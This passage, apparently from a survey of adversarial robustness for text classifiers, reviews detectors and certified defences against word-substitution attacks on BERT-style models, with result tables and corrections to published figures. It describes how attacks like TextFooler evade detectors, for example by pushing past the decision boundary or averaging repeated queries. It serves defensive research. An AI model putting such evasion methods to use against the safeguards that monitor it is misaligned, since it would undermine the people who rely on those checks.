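The attacks ran against the defended classifier, but RSE's randomness interferes with their search. When confidence drops after a PWWS substitution, the cause may be RSE's random replacements rather than the substitution itself. Part of the high accuracy under attack may therefore reflect noise in the search, which an attacker could reduce by submitting each candidate several times and averaging the outputs.

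### Voting one word at a time

RS&V changes many words at once, but a single change is often enough to undo an attack. The detector CheckHARD (Nguyen-Son et al., 2022) and its successor VoteTRANS replace one word at a time. CheckHARD tries every substitute for a word and calculates the share of the resulting texts whose label differs from the original's. It flags the text if this share exceeds a threshold for any word. In CheckHARD's tests on SST-2, about half of the attacked sentences contained only one altered word.

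VoteTRANS uses a majority vote instead of the threshold. It takes its substitute words, and the limits on them, from an existing attack, called the auxiliary attack. It can also use other classifiers trained for the same task, called support models.

1. Classify the text X and call the label y.
2. Rank the words by importance, using the auxiliary attack's own method.
3. Take the first word and replace it with each permitted substitute in turn, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.
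4. Classify every resulting text with the target classifier and with any support models, and count the labels.
5. Flag X if y does not win the vote or only ties for first place. Otherwise, go on to the next word.
6. Treat X as ordinary if no word raises an alarm.

The ranking only saves time, so VoteTRANS can work with a classifier that outputs only labels. RS&V can't sum logits in that case and would have to count votes instead.

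In the transport example, the CNN's prediction returns to science and technology when "wireless" or "radio" replaces "radiocommunication". When "plan" or "task" replaces "project", a word the attack did not alter, the CNN still predicts business, but RoBERTa, the support model, assigns both versions to science and technology. The vote is tied, so VoteTRANS raises an alarm.

The tie rule gives the support model great influence. With one support model, it and the target classifier each cast half the votes. If the support model consistently votes for a different label, the original label can at most tie. VoteTRANS therefore partly measures whether the two classifiers disagree about the text, and an attack computed against one classifier often fails to fool another.

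Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared VoteTRANS with FGWS and WDR, but not with RS&V. They tuned FGWS and WDR on PWWS attacks on IMDb. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with RoBERTa as the support model. Rotten Tomatoes contains film review snippets averaging 19 words.

| Dataset | Attack | FGWS | WDR | VoteTRANS, same auxiliary attack | VoteTRANS, PWWS as auxiliary |
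|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 89.5 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| IMDb | BAE | 65.6 | 88.0 | 97.7 | 96.3 |
| AG's News | PWWS | 89.5 | 93.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| AG's News | BAE | 55.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 78.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 29.4 | 68.5 | 79.1 | 65.5 |

VoteTRANS does best on long reviews. Its advantage on short ones depends partly on knowing which attack was used. When its auxiliary attack is PWWS but the actual attack is BAE, it scores lower than WDR on Rotten Tomatoes.

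A further test, with PWWS attacks on a CNN for AG's News, separated the effect of a support model from the effect of knowing the attack. Without a support model but with PWWS as its auxiliary attack, VoteTRANS had an F1 score of 95.2%, compared with 90.6% for FGWS and 91.1% for WDR, both trained on PWWS. With neither a support model nor knowledge of the attack, VoteTRANS still did about as well as those detectors with eleven other auxiliary attacks, scoring between 88.1% and 94.6%. It scored 41.4% with a twelfth, Checklist, which only swaps in neutral items such as names and numbers.

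One can also estimate the false positive rate from the published scores, because the tests used equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts. With PWWS as both the attack and the auxiliary, the rate is about 5% on IMDb, 7% on AG's News and 22% on Rotten Tomatoes. On AG's News it rises to about 25% when the attack is BAE and the auxiliary is still PWWS. The ordinary texts in each test were the originals of the successfully attacked ones, and BAE probably succeeded mainly on texts already close to the decision boundary. Like RS&V, VoteTRANS has no threshold that a defender could raise to reduce these rates.

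For some texts, replacing a single word is more likely to change the classifier's label on the original than on the attacked version. DistilBERT correctly labelled the snippet "your children will be occupied for 72 minutes" negative, but 29 of 39 single-word replacements changed the label. After PWWS changed "children" to "child", only 1 of 42 replacements did, so VoteTRANS missed the attack. Such easily attacked originals accounted for 40.7% of VoteTRANS's misses in this test on short reviews.

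Nguyen-Son and colleagues also made PWWS continue until the CNN was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. On AG's News, VoteTRANS still had an F1 score of 79.2%, while WDR fell to 25.0%. Only 19 attacked texts reached that level of confidence, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that these detectors work partly because attacked texts lie close to the decision boundary, which may also be true of RS&V. When PWWS had to fool both the CNN and VoteTRANS, its success rate on AG's News fell from 88.8% to 0.4%.

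Replacing words one at a time takes many predictions. With RoBERTa as support, VoteTRANS averaged 216 predictions per text on AG's News and 1,151 on IMDb, compared with 26 for RS&V. VoteTRANS stops at the first suspicious word, so an attacked IMDb review took 0.37 seconds. It has to check every word of an ordinary review, which took 17.52 seconds, and most texts that a deployed system receives are ordinary. Checking only the most important 5% of words on IMDb reduced the average to 61 predictions and lowered the F1 score from 95.4% to 94.7%.

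## Random masking, regenerated text and provable guarantees

A certificate proves that no attack within stated limits can change the label a classifier gives a particular text. RS&V and VoteTRANS offer no such proof, so an untried attack might defeat them. Voting over randomly edited copies of a text can provide certificates even for BERT, which is so large that IBP's bounds are too loose. The proof depends on how often the random edits hide the attacker's changes, not on the network's design.

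### A certificate from random masking

Suppose a system keeps 10 random words of a 100-word text, masks the other 90 and classifies what remains. It repeats the process many times and returns the most frequent label. Let p be the probability that a masked copy gets the true label.

An attacker now replaces three words. Every masked copy of the original has a counterpart made from the attacked text by keeping the same positions. If none of the three altered positions is kept, the two copies are identical and the classifier must give them the same label. The probability of this is

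C(97, 10) / C(100, 10) = (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.727.

The other 27.3% of copies contain at least one altered word. At worst, the attacker controls the labels of all these copies, so p can fall by at most 0.273. If p was above 0.773, it stays above 0.5 and the true label still wins, whichever words the attacker chose.

For a text of h words with k kept and d altered, the largest possible shift is

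Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

and the label is safe if p − Δ > 0.5. In a long text, Δ is close to 1 − (1 − d/h)ᵏ. If the attacker may change a tenth of the words, the system can keep at most six words per copy, because 0.9⁷ is already below 0.5. Few classifiers can judge a film review from six random words.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues developed this method as RanMASK in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2023), adapting a certificate for images. They train the classifier on masked texts so that it can handle the gaps. They also derive a tighter bound, p(x) − p(x′) ≤ βΔ, where x is the original text and x′ the attacked one. β is the share of masked copies of x that get the true label, counting only copies that keep at least one of the positions the attacker will alter. The bound is tighter because the attacker can take votes from the true label only on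 copies that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

But β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues averaged it over random positions, found it very close to p, and used p in its place. In the example above, this lowers the required p from 0.773 to 0.688. But attackers do not pick positions at random, and only the version with β = 1 is a proof against every choice of words. Suppose p is 0.70 and the classifier is right on every copy that contains one of the three chosen words. Then β is 1 and the attack can push p down to 0.427, but the text still passes the approximate test, which gives a lower limit of 0.509.

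### What RanMASK can certify

Zeng and colleagues report the median certified robustness, the number of altered words that at least half of the test texts can withstand. Their main results, with RoBERTa as the classifier, are five words on AG's News and two on SST-2.

These figures appear to be one too high. When the system masks 20% of the words, an altered word stays unmasked in 80% of the copies, so the bound can't certify even a single change. Yet the published median for SST-2 at that rate is one word. The discrepancy arises because the printed algorithm raises the number of altered words until the test fails, then returns the number at which it failed. The last column of the table subtracts one from the published figures.

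| Dataset | Words masked (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Published median | Corrected median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 40 | 96.2 | 1 | 0 |
| AG's News | 70 | 94.5 | 2 | 1 |
| AG's News | 80 | 92.0 | 3 | 2 |
| AG's News | 90 | 91.1 | 5 | 4 |
| AG's News | 95 | 85.8 | 5 | 4 |
| SST-2 | 30 | 92.4 | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 70 | 83.3 | 2 | 1 |
| SST-2 | 80 | 81.4 | 2 | 1 |
| SST-2 | 90 | 49.6 | None | None |

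The corrected figures still use p in place of β. For a 43-word news item with four words kept, certifying four changes requires a p of about 0.75 with this approximation and 0.83 under the strict bound.

On SST-2, a masking rate of 90% hides a decisive word such as "love" in nine copies out of ten, so accuracy collapses. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) also found that RanMASK lost more accuracy on ordinary AG's News texts than other defences. Lowering the masking rate from 90% to 30% recovered some of that accuracy, but RanMASK provides no provable guarantee at 30%.

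The system can't classify every possible masked copy, so it estimates p from a sample. Zeng and colleagues use 5,000 copies and compute a lower limit for p that holds with 95% confidence. If 4,000 of the 5,000 copies get the true label, the limit is about 0.79, which is enough to certify the 100-word example. If 80 of 100 copies do, the limit is about 0.72, which is too low. Even with the larger sample, the procedure has up to a 5% chance of certifying a text that isn't safe. The proof also covers only the vote over all possible copies, so a deployed system that votes over a smaller sample can still get a close case wrong.

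### Random synonyms in place of masks

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, obtain a certificate from random synonyms. For every word x in a text X, SAFER draws a replacement at random from a set P_x, which it calls the perturbation set. This gives a random text Z, and the smoothed classifier returns the label c with the highest probability

g(X, c) = P(f(Z) = c).

If an attacker swaps x for x′, SAFER draws from P_x′ instead of P_x. The more words the two sets share, the less the swap can achieve. Let q_x be the smallest share of P_x that also belongs to P_x′, over all the synonyms x′ that the attacker may use. If the attacker may change R words, no class probability can move by more than

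q_X = 1 − (the product of the R smallest values of q_x in the text).

SAFER certifies the true label y if g(X, y) exceeds the runner-up's probability by more than 2q_X, because an attacker could lower the true label's probability by up to q_X and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. Suppose five words in a review have an overlap of 0.95 and all the others have an overlap of 1. Then q_X = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226, so the true label needs a lead of more than about 0.45, which a split of 75% to 25% provides.

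An overlap of 1 is common because of how SAFER builds the sets. It links each word to its synonyms, links those to their own synonyms, and so on. If the resulting group has at most 100 words, every member has the whole group as its perturbation set. Swapping one member for another then has no effect, just as when SEM gives two words the same code. In larger groups, each word's set contains the 100 members nearest to it, and the overlap is only partial.

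The limit of 100 is a compromise. With a limit of 20, a CNN labelled 88.5% of unattacked IMDb reviews correctly, but Ye and colleagues could certify only 65.6%. With 100, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%, presumably because long chains of synonyms lead to words with quite different meanings.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies. With SAFER, it reached 87.4% for BERT on IMDb, where TextFooler had cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the better of two IBP methods.

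SAFER's guarantee holds even if the attacker changes every word, but only if the replacements are synonyms from a table that the defender knows. An attack that takes substitutes from a language model can use words outside that table. RanMASK's guarantee covers any replacement, including misspellings, but only for a few words. As with SEM, the guarantee can hurt the defender, because it also covers replacing "love" with "hate", after which the certified label is wrong.

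### Deleting words, and deleting more from longer texts

RanMASK's proof assumes that the attacked text has as many words as the original, so it does not cover inserted or removed words. Random deletion can cover them. If the system deletes the word an attacker inserted, the remaining text could also have come from the original.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) guarantee resistance to any combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total, called the edit distance. They contrast this guarantee with that of Text-CRS, a 2023 method that covers reordered words and small shifts in word vectors but typically can't guarantee resistance to even one arbitrary edit.

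Earlier deletion methods removed the same share of every text. If the system deletes 90% of the words at random, d substituted words all disappear with probability 0.9ᵈ. That falls below one half at seven words, so even a perfect classifier can't get a certificate for more than six substitutions, however long the text. AdaptDel makes the deletion rate depend on the length |x|:

ψ(x) = max(p_min, 1 − k / |x|).

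The first term is a minimum rate, which prevents short texts from losing all protection. Under the second, a text keeps about k words whatever its length. With a minimum rate of 90%, an average length of 200 words and k = 20, a 1,000-word text loses 98% of its words, and the ceiling rises from 6 substitutions to 34. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they change the length and therefore the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues derive bounds for each combination of edits and check them one by one. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best k in each group.

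Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa on IMDb, five-class Yelp reviews, spam e-mail and unreliable news. Compared with RanMASK and fixed-rate deletion, the mean number of certified edits rose by more than 50% on average, while accuracy without an attack fell by at most 2%. The gains were largest for long texts and for datasets with widely varying lengths. They also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With 50,000 possible tokens and 200 positions, each extra substitution multiplies the count by a million or more, so this increase may mean only about five more edits.

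Like RanMASK, AdaptDel counts edits without regard to meaning, a limitation Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to certify models that rank documents rather than classify text.

### Refilling the gaps

A classifier that wasn't trained on masked text does badly on it, so a masked language model can fill the gaps first. DISP does this only for words it flags as possibly altered, whereas purification by random masking doesn't try to detect the altered words.

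*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) describes a defense that masks random words and also inserts masks between words. BERT fills the masks to produce ten copies of the text, and the system averages the classifier's probabilities across them. In the main version of the defense, one BERT model both fills the masks and classifies the text, and its training includes deliberately perturbed word vectors.

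The attacks ran against the defended system. On IMDb, TextFooler with 12 candidates per word cut BERT's accuracy to 20.4% without the defence and to 81.5% with it. With 50 candidates, the figures were 2.8% and 51.0%. The defence helped less on AG's News, where accuracy with 50 candidates was 19.4% without it and 34.9% with it.

Refilling a text once achieves little. In a test on 100 IMDb reviews attacked with TextFooler, accuracy was 10% without a defence. When a separate, ordinary BERT refilled the text, accuracy rose to 20% with one refilled copy and 72% with several. Joint training and disturbed vectors raised it to 86%.

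In one review, a few changes such as "revolves" to "spins" were enough to fool plain BERT. Against the defended system, TextFooler substituted many words, producing "I know the wonderful general sense to knows that oils can not last endless", and still failed. The refilled versions kept many of these substitutes, but the system remained about 80% confident in the right label.

Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, separate the two jobs:

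1. Make 11 copies of the text and mask a random 30% of the tokens in each.
2. Fill the gaps with a BERT model that has had further training on ordinary texts from the same dataset.
3. Classify each copy with an unmodified classifier and combine the results.

They tried three ways of combining the results. The first averages the copies' probabilities. The second reports each category's share of the votes, such as 0.8 and 0.2. The third reports 1 for the winning category and 0 for the rest. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack. DeepWordBug alters characters instead of whole words, and the numbers after TextFooler are candidate substitutes per word.

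| Dataset | Attack | No defence (%) | Averaged probabilities (%) | Vote shares (%) | Winner only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | DeepWordBug | 37.1 | 68.9 | 79.2 | 87.8 |
| AG's News | TextFooler, 12 | 29.5 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 85.8 |
| AG's News | TextFooler, 50 | 16.5 | 53.5 | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| IMDb | DeepWordBug | 33.4 | 63.0 | 71.0 | 78.0 |
| IMDb | TextFooler, 12 | 5.3 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
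| IMDb | TextFooler, 50 | 0.9 | – | – | 64.0 |

Accuracy without an attack stayed between 95.6% and 96.3% on AG's News. The IMDb tests used only 100 reviews, so those figures have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points.

The last two columns, vote shares and "winner only", use the same rule, so they always produce the same label from the same 11 copies. The gap of almost 15 points between them under TextFooler with 50 candidates must therefore come from what the attacker can see. When the output is always 1 or 0, a substitution that changes the prediction for three of the 11 copies looks no better than one that changes none, so TextFooler's greedy search can't tell which substitutions bring it closer to changing the label. An attack designed for label-only access, such as HLA, would not have this problem, but Gietz and Kalita did not test one.

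MaskPure's comparison with Li and colleagues is fairer when it averages probabilities, because they also average. With averaging, MaskPure is well ahead on AG's News with 50 candidates (53.5% against 34.9%), about level with 12 (63.9% against 61.5%) and behind on IMDb with 12 (73.0% against 81.5%). It achieves these results without adversarial training.

### Votes that hide the attacker's progress

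SAFER and RanMASK benefit from the same effect, as Zeng and colleagues found when they attacked BERT on AG's News with TextFooler.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, summed logits (%) | Accuracy under attack, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3 | 51.9 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2 | 68.6 |

When only 5% of the words are masked, almost every altered word remains in almost every copy, and no certificate is possible. Yet under majority voting, masking 5% appears stronger than masking 90%. The copies are so alike that the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label, so a single substitution rarely changes the vote count. Zeng and colleagues recommend summed logits for judging a defence and majority voting for deployment. Gietz and Kalita use the 68.6% RanMASK result as their comparison under TextFooler.

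SAFER's 26.1% does not contradict its certificate, which applies to the majority vote and not to summed logits.

Randomness alone can also mislead the attack's search, as it may have done with RSE. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a random-masking model resisted attacks best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as the number grew, because more copies give the attacker a steadier signal. The paper concludes that much of random masking's apparent robustness comes from disrupting the attack's search. Its own method, RSMI, adds noise inside the network and uses gradients to choose which words to mask. With only the gradient-guided masking and no noise, attacks tended to succeed less often as the number of masks increased.

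MaskPure also claims a certificate. A deterministic filler completes identical masked copies in the same way, so RanMASK's bound and its approximation of β carry over. The published median is one certified word at masking rates from 10% to 50% and two at 60% and 70%. Certifying one word at a 10% rate is impossible, so these medians also seem to be one too high. MaskPure has no certificate at the 30% rate used for the accuracy figures above.

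More recent defences repair the classifier's internal representation of the text rather than the words themselves. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes Li and colleagues' method as the forerunner of defences based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step. One of these, DiffuseDef, adds noise to the encoder's output, removes it in several steps, and averages the results before classification.

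### Rewriting with a large language model

A large language model can rewrite the whole text in one step. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts that TextFooler had altered, then passed the results to the original classifier. BERT correctly labelled 81.3% of the rewritten texts on AG's News, with 50 candidates per word, and 73.5% on IMDb.

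These results are little evidence of how well a real defence would work, because the prompt contained the correct label. It described the misclassification as the result of an attack, gave both the wrong and the right category, and included an instruction to write a sentence of similar meaning that would be classified correctly. A system that already had the right category would not need a classifier. GPT-3.5 could also have used the label to add new clues to the topic, even if the attack had removed all the original ones.

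Moraffah and colleagues tried two simpler prompts on AG's News. Without the instruction to make the text fit the correct label, accuracy was 78%. With a plain request for a paraphrase, which mentions no labels, it was 52.7%. This last figure is the best guide to how well the method could work in practice. It is higher than Li and colleagues' 34.9%, but TextFooler attacked their defended system directly, while GPT-3.5 received texts designed to fool the undefended classifier.

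Rewriting an attacked text can restore the correct label without restoring the original wording. In one news item, TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa". GPT-3.5 kept the altered phrase and rearranged the rest, and the classifier again assigned the correct category, with 99.4% confidence.

Rewriting the text with a language model can also change its meaning. A business report said that US consumer prices had dropped as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. TextFooler replaced "reversed" with "quashed", among other changes, and GPT-3.5 then wrote that prices had fallen "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The report was still about business, so its label was still correct. In a film review, a reversal like this could turn praise into criticism, and a classifier that labelled the rewrite correctly would be wrong about the original. Random refilling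 carries a similar risk, since "good" and "bad" fit many of the same gaps. Unlike a single rewrite, it has a safeguard, because at a masking rate of 30% any given word stays in about 70% of the copies.

Moraffah and colleagues did not measure how often this happens to ordinary texts. They report an accuracy of about 95% on unattacked texts, but that is for the classifier alone, without any rewriting.

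## Detecting attacks from the classifier's own responses

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the text just past the decision boundary, as in the romantic comedy example. Small changes can easily move the text back across the boundary, so a detector can make such changes and measure how much the classifier's output changes. *RTD-Guard* relies on the same fragility when it masks suspicious words.

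A detector can also examine the classifier's features, the numbers the network computes for a text just before it assigns a label. An ordinary positive review has features similar to those of other positive reviews, while the features of an attacked text tend to fall between two categories, where there are few other texts.

### Removing one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measure the reaction to the removal of each word, which they call the word-level differential reaction (WDR). If y* is the predicted label of text x, the score of word xᵢ is

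WDR(xᵢ, f) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max f(x∖xᵢ)_y, over all y other than y*.

Here x∖xᵢ is the text with xᵢ replaced by an "unknown" marker, and f gives the logit for each category. The score is positive if the label stays the same without the word and negative if it changes.

In one film review, an attack changed the predicted label from negative to positive by replacing "the worst trash" with "the tough trash" and "a sick joke" with "a silly joke". The table shows the predicted label's logit minus the other label's logit.

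| Word removed | Original review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" or "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" or "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either substitute restores the correct label. Even removing "absolutely", which the attack did not change, eliminates most of the gap in the attacked review but makes almost no difference in the original. Yet a gap of 4.02 corresponds to 98% confidence, so removing one word can correct the label even when the classifier is confident in the wrong one.

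The detector sorts the scores of all the words in a text, pads the list with zeros to a fixed length and passes it to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 1,500 ordinary IMDb reviews and 1,500 altered by PWWS. XGBoost's F1 score was 92.4%, and five other types of model scored between 90.4% and 92.0%, so the choice of model matters little. The first three scores in the sorted list had the most influence, as expected if attacks depend on a few words.

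Mosca and colleagues also trained a version on AG's News and tested both on other classifiers, datasets and attacks without retraining. WDR had a higher F1 score than FGWS in 23 of 28 tests and led by an average of 9 points across all 28. Much of that lead came from the six tests with BAE, whose substitutes are often too common for FGWS to detect. In the other 22 tests, WDR led by an average of 3 points.

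WDR did worst on the short snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, where its F1 score was between 69% and 76%. In a short text, a single word can decide the label even without an attack. On IMDb, the detector caught 95.2% of PWWS attacks and wrongly flagged 10.5% of ordinary reviews. Lowering its threshold raised these figures to 98.4% and 17.7%.

WDR needs labelled attacks for training and one query to the classifier for every word. Accurate probabilities would be enough, without the network's internals, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

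### Looking for unusual features

Robust density estimation (RDE) needs only one pass through the classifier and no attacked texts, but it does need access to the features. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimate how the features of ordinary training texts are distributed and flag any text whose features are unlikely under that distribution. They assume that the features z of texts in category k follow a multivariate bell curve:

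p(z | k) ∝ exp{−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)}.

The vector μ_k is the centre of the category, and the matrix Σ_k describes how its features vary together. The formula gives a low likelihood to a text far from the centre, especially in a direction in which the category's texts hardly vary.

This sensitivity causes trouble in practice. BERT produces 768 features per text, and some combinations of them have a variance of only about 10⁻¹². Inverting Σ_k means dividing by such numbers, so a tiny error in estimating the centre can overwhelm the result. A few unusual training texts can also shift the estimates. RDE therefore corrects for both problems before it scores a new text:

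1. Use kernel principal component analysis, which can capture curved patterns, to reduce the 768 features to the 100 that account for most of the variation.
2. For each category, estimate μ_k and Σ_k from only slightly more than half of the training texts, chosen so that Σ_k has the smallest possible determinant. This selects a compact group and leaves out the outliers.
3. For a new text, compute the likelihood of its features under the distribution for its predicted label, and flag the text if the likelihood is too low.

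The table gives the percentage of attacks on BERT that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%. The "plain" version fits the bell curve without either correction.

| Dataset | Attack | Plain | RDE | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 86.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 75.7 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| IMDb | BAE | 81.8 | 93.8 | 62.1 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 33.3 | 66.1 | 60.8 |
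| SST-2 | PWWS | 23.2 | 54.3 | 79.9 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 32.6 | 48.0 | 34.7 |

The corrections help most on SST-2, but RDE still misses a third to a half of the attacks on these short sentences. Yoo and colleagues also report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier.

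These tests included only attacks that had changed the label. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attempts, RDE did much worse on BAE and TF-adj, the two attacks that fail most often. This suggests that RDE mainly detects texts whose label has changed, although some failed attempts were almost identical to the original texts and would be hard for any detector to find.

### Attacks that go far past the boundary

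If a detector depends on attacked texts lying near the decision boundary, an attacker can keep substituting words until the text is far from it. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) created such "far-boundary" examples by changing existing attacks to stop only when the classifier's confidence in the wrong label reaches a threshold ε. They set ε to 90% for SST-2, AG's News and Yelp, which made the average confidence about the same for attacked and ordinary texts.

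Going further is only slightly harder for the attacker. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 95.1% to 94.8%, and the average number of queries rose from 95 to 108. On AG's News, the success rate fell from 81.4% to 77.4%. Crowdworkers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning, and the average for SST-2 fell from 3.96 to 3.90.

In one text about American football, changing "the Steelers still rock" to "the Steelers still trembles" produced the wrong label with 57% confidence. Also replacing "still" with "again" raised the confidence to 95%. Some far-boundary examples do change the facts, though. In a news item about a research centre, "the next five years" became "the next five decades", which changes the meaning but not the topic.

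Yin and colleagues compared RDE and FGWS with a simple detector that flags any text for which the classifier's confidence is low. The table gives the percentage of TextFooler attacks on BERT that each caught at a false positive rate of 10%, along with the results for ADDMU, Yin and colleagues' own detector.

| Dataset | Attack stops | Low confidence | RDE | FGWS | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
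| SST-2 | When the label changes | 64.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 67.1 |
| SST-2 | At 90% confidence | 31.2 | 31.9 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| AG's News | When the label changes | 95.2 | 96.0 | 83.0 | 99.2 |
| AG's News | At 90% confidence | 82.0 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 97.5 |
| Yelp | When the label changes | 73.9 | 72.0 | 67.1 | 78.7 |
| Yelp | At 90% confidence | 66.0 | 31.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 |

Checking for low confidence detected ordinary TextFooler attacks about as well as RDE did. This is strong evidence that much of RDE's success came from TextFooler's rule of stopping as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. FGWS remained effective against attacks that continued past that point because it looks for rare words, and further substitutions usually add more of them.

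Yin and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the earlier detectors are worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They take an F1 score of 50% as chance, and RDE scored between 31% and 48% in the tests they highlight. But a detector that flagged a random 10% of all texts would have an F1 score of only about 17%. RDE's AUC in the same tests was between 73% and 85%, well above chance.

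Yoo and colleagues had tried a similar attack on IMDb and found a milder effect, with RDE's AUC falling by about 3 points for BERT and 5 to 6 for RoBERTa. The two results are compatible, because AUC can fall only slightly even when detection drops sharply at the thresholds a defender would use. On Yelp, Yin and colleagues found that RDE's AUC fell by only 7 points, while the share of attacks it caught at a 10% false positive rate fell by more than half.

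Yoo and colleagues recovered 1 to 2.5 points of AUC by briefly retraining the classifier on 80 attacked texts that the detector had already caught. They also strengthened attacks until the classifier was 99% confident in the wrong label. These attacks evaded RDE, but the altered texts had more grammatical errors and were less similar to the originals, so a reader or another detector might notice them.

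Yin and colleagues did not test WDR, but in a small test by Nguyen-Son and colleagues, its F1 score fell sharply against high-confidence attacks. Attackers can also undermine a detector by making it raise false alarms, which is the aim of *RedHerring Attack*.

### Measuring uncertainty in two ways

ADDMU detects attacks by measuring uncertainty that remains when the classifier's confidence is high. It combines data uncertainty, which is how much the classifier's output varies when the text is changed, with model uncertainty, which is how much the output varies when the network is changed.

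For data uncertainty, ADDMU masks random words in N copies of the text and computes

DU(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − p_y(xᵢ)),

where p_y(xᵢ) is the probability of the original label y for copy xᵢ. The main tests on single texts used 100 copies, 25 each at masking rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. This is close to the random masking that RanMASK uses for voting, but here the defender needs only the average loss of confidence.

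To measure model uncertainty, ADDMU classifies the unchanged text ten times with dropout switched on, which disables random parts of the network and is normally used only during training. The score is the variance of each category's probability over the ten passes, averaged over the categories. In practice, Yin and colleagues also averaged this score over ten lightly masked copies of the text.

To put the two scores on the same scale, ADDMU computes the share of ordinary texts that score at least as high on each, then multiplies the two shares. If 5% of ordinary texts score at least as high as a given text on model uncertainty and 10% do on data uncertainty, the product is 0.005. ADDMU flags the texts with the smallest products.

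On AG's News, data uncertainty alone caught 98.9% of ordinary TextFooler attacks, and adding model uncertainty raised this only to 99.2%. Model uncertainty alone caught 82.0%. On SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, model uncertainty caught more attacks than data uncertainty. ADDMU was also less resistant to far-boundary attacks on SNLI, where the share of TextFooler attacks it caught fell from 68.9% to 53.6%.

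Some of ADDMU's misses may not have been attacks. Yin and colleagues asked crowdworkers to relabel texts from SST-2 that BAE had altered. The workers thought the sentiment had changed in 60% of the texts ADDMU missed, but in only 14% of those it caught. In one miss, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen", so the classifier's new label was correct.

ADDMU uses only the classifier's probabilities, but the defender must run the network with dropout on, which an ordinary online service does not allow. ADDMU doesn't train on attacks, though Yin and colleagues used about 100 attacked texts to choose its settings.

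### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

A method from August 2025 looks at how far a text's internal representation moves, rather than its label probabilities. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use the following steps:

1. Average the vectors in the network's final layer over all the tokens. The result, e, is the text's embedding.
2. Rank the words by importance, using the size of the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each word's vector. TextShield ranks words in much the same way.
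3. Mask each of the K most important words in turn, with the rest of the text intact, and compute the new embedding ẽ_k.
4. Record the sensitivity of each masked word, s_k = 1 − cos(e, ẽ_k), which is 0 if the embedding keeps its direction.
5. Arrange the sensitivities and importance scores in the order of the words, with zeros for words that GPS did not mask. A small bidirectional LSTM trained on attacked and ordinary texts then classifies the pattern.

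Tuck and Verma tested all 18 combinations of three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a masked language model, and DeepWordBug alters characters. The table gives average accuracy for K = 20. The sharpness detector measures how steeply the classifier's loss rises around a text.

| Attack | GPS (%) | GPS with random words (%) | TextShield (%) | Sharpness (%) |
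|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| TextFooler | 89.4 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9 | 83.4 | 85.4 | 84.9 |

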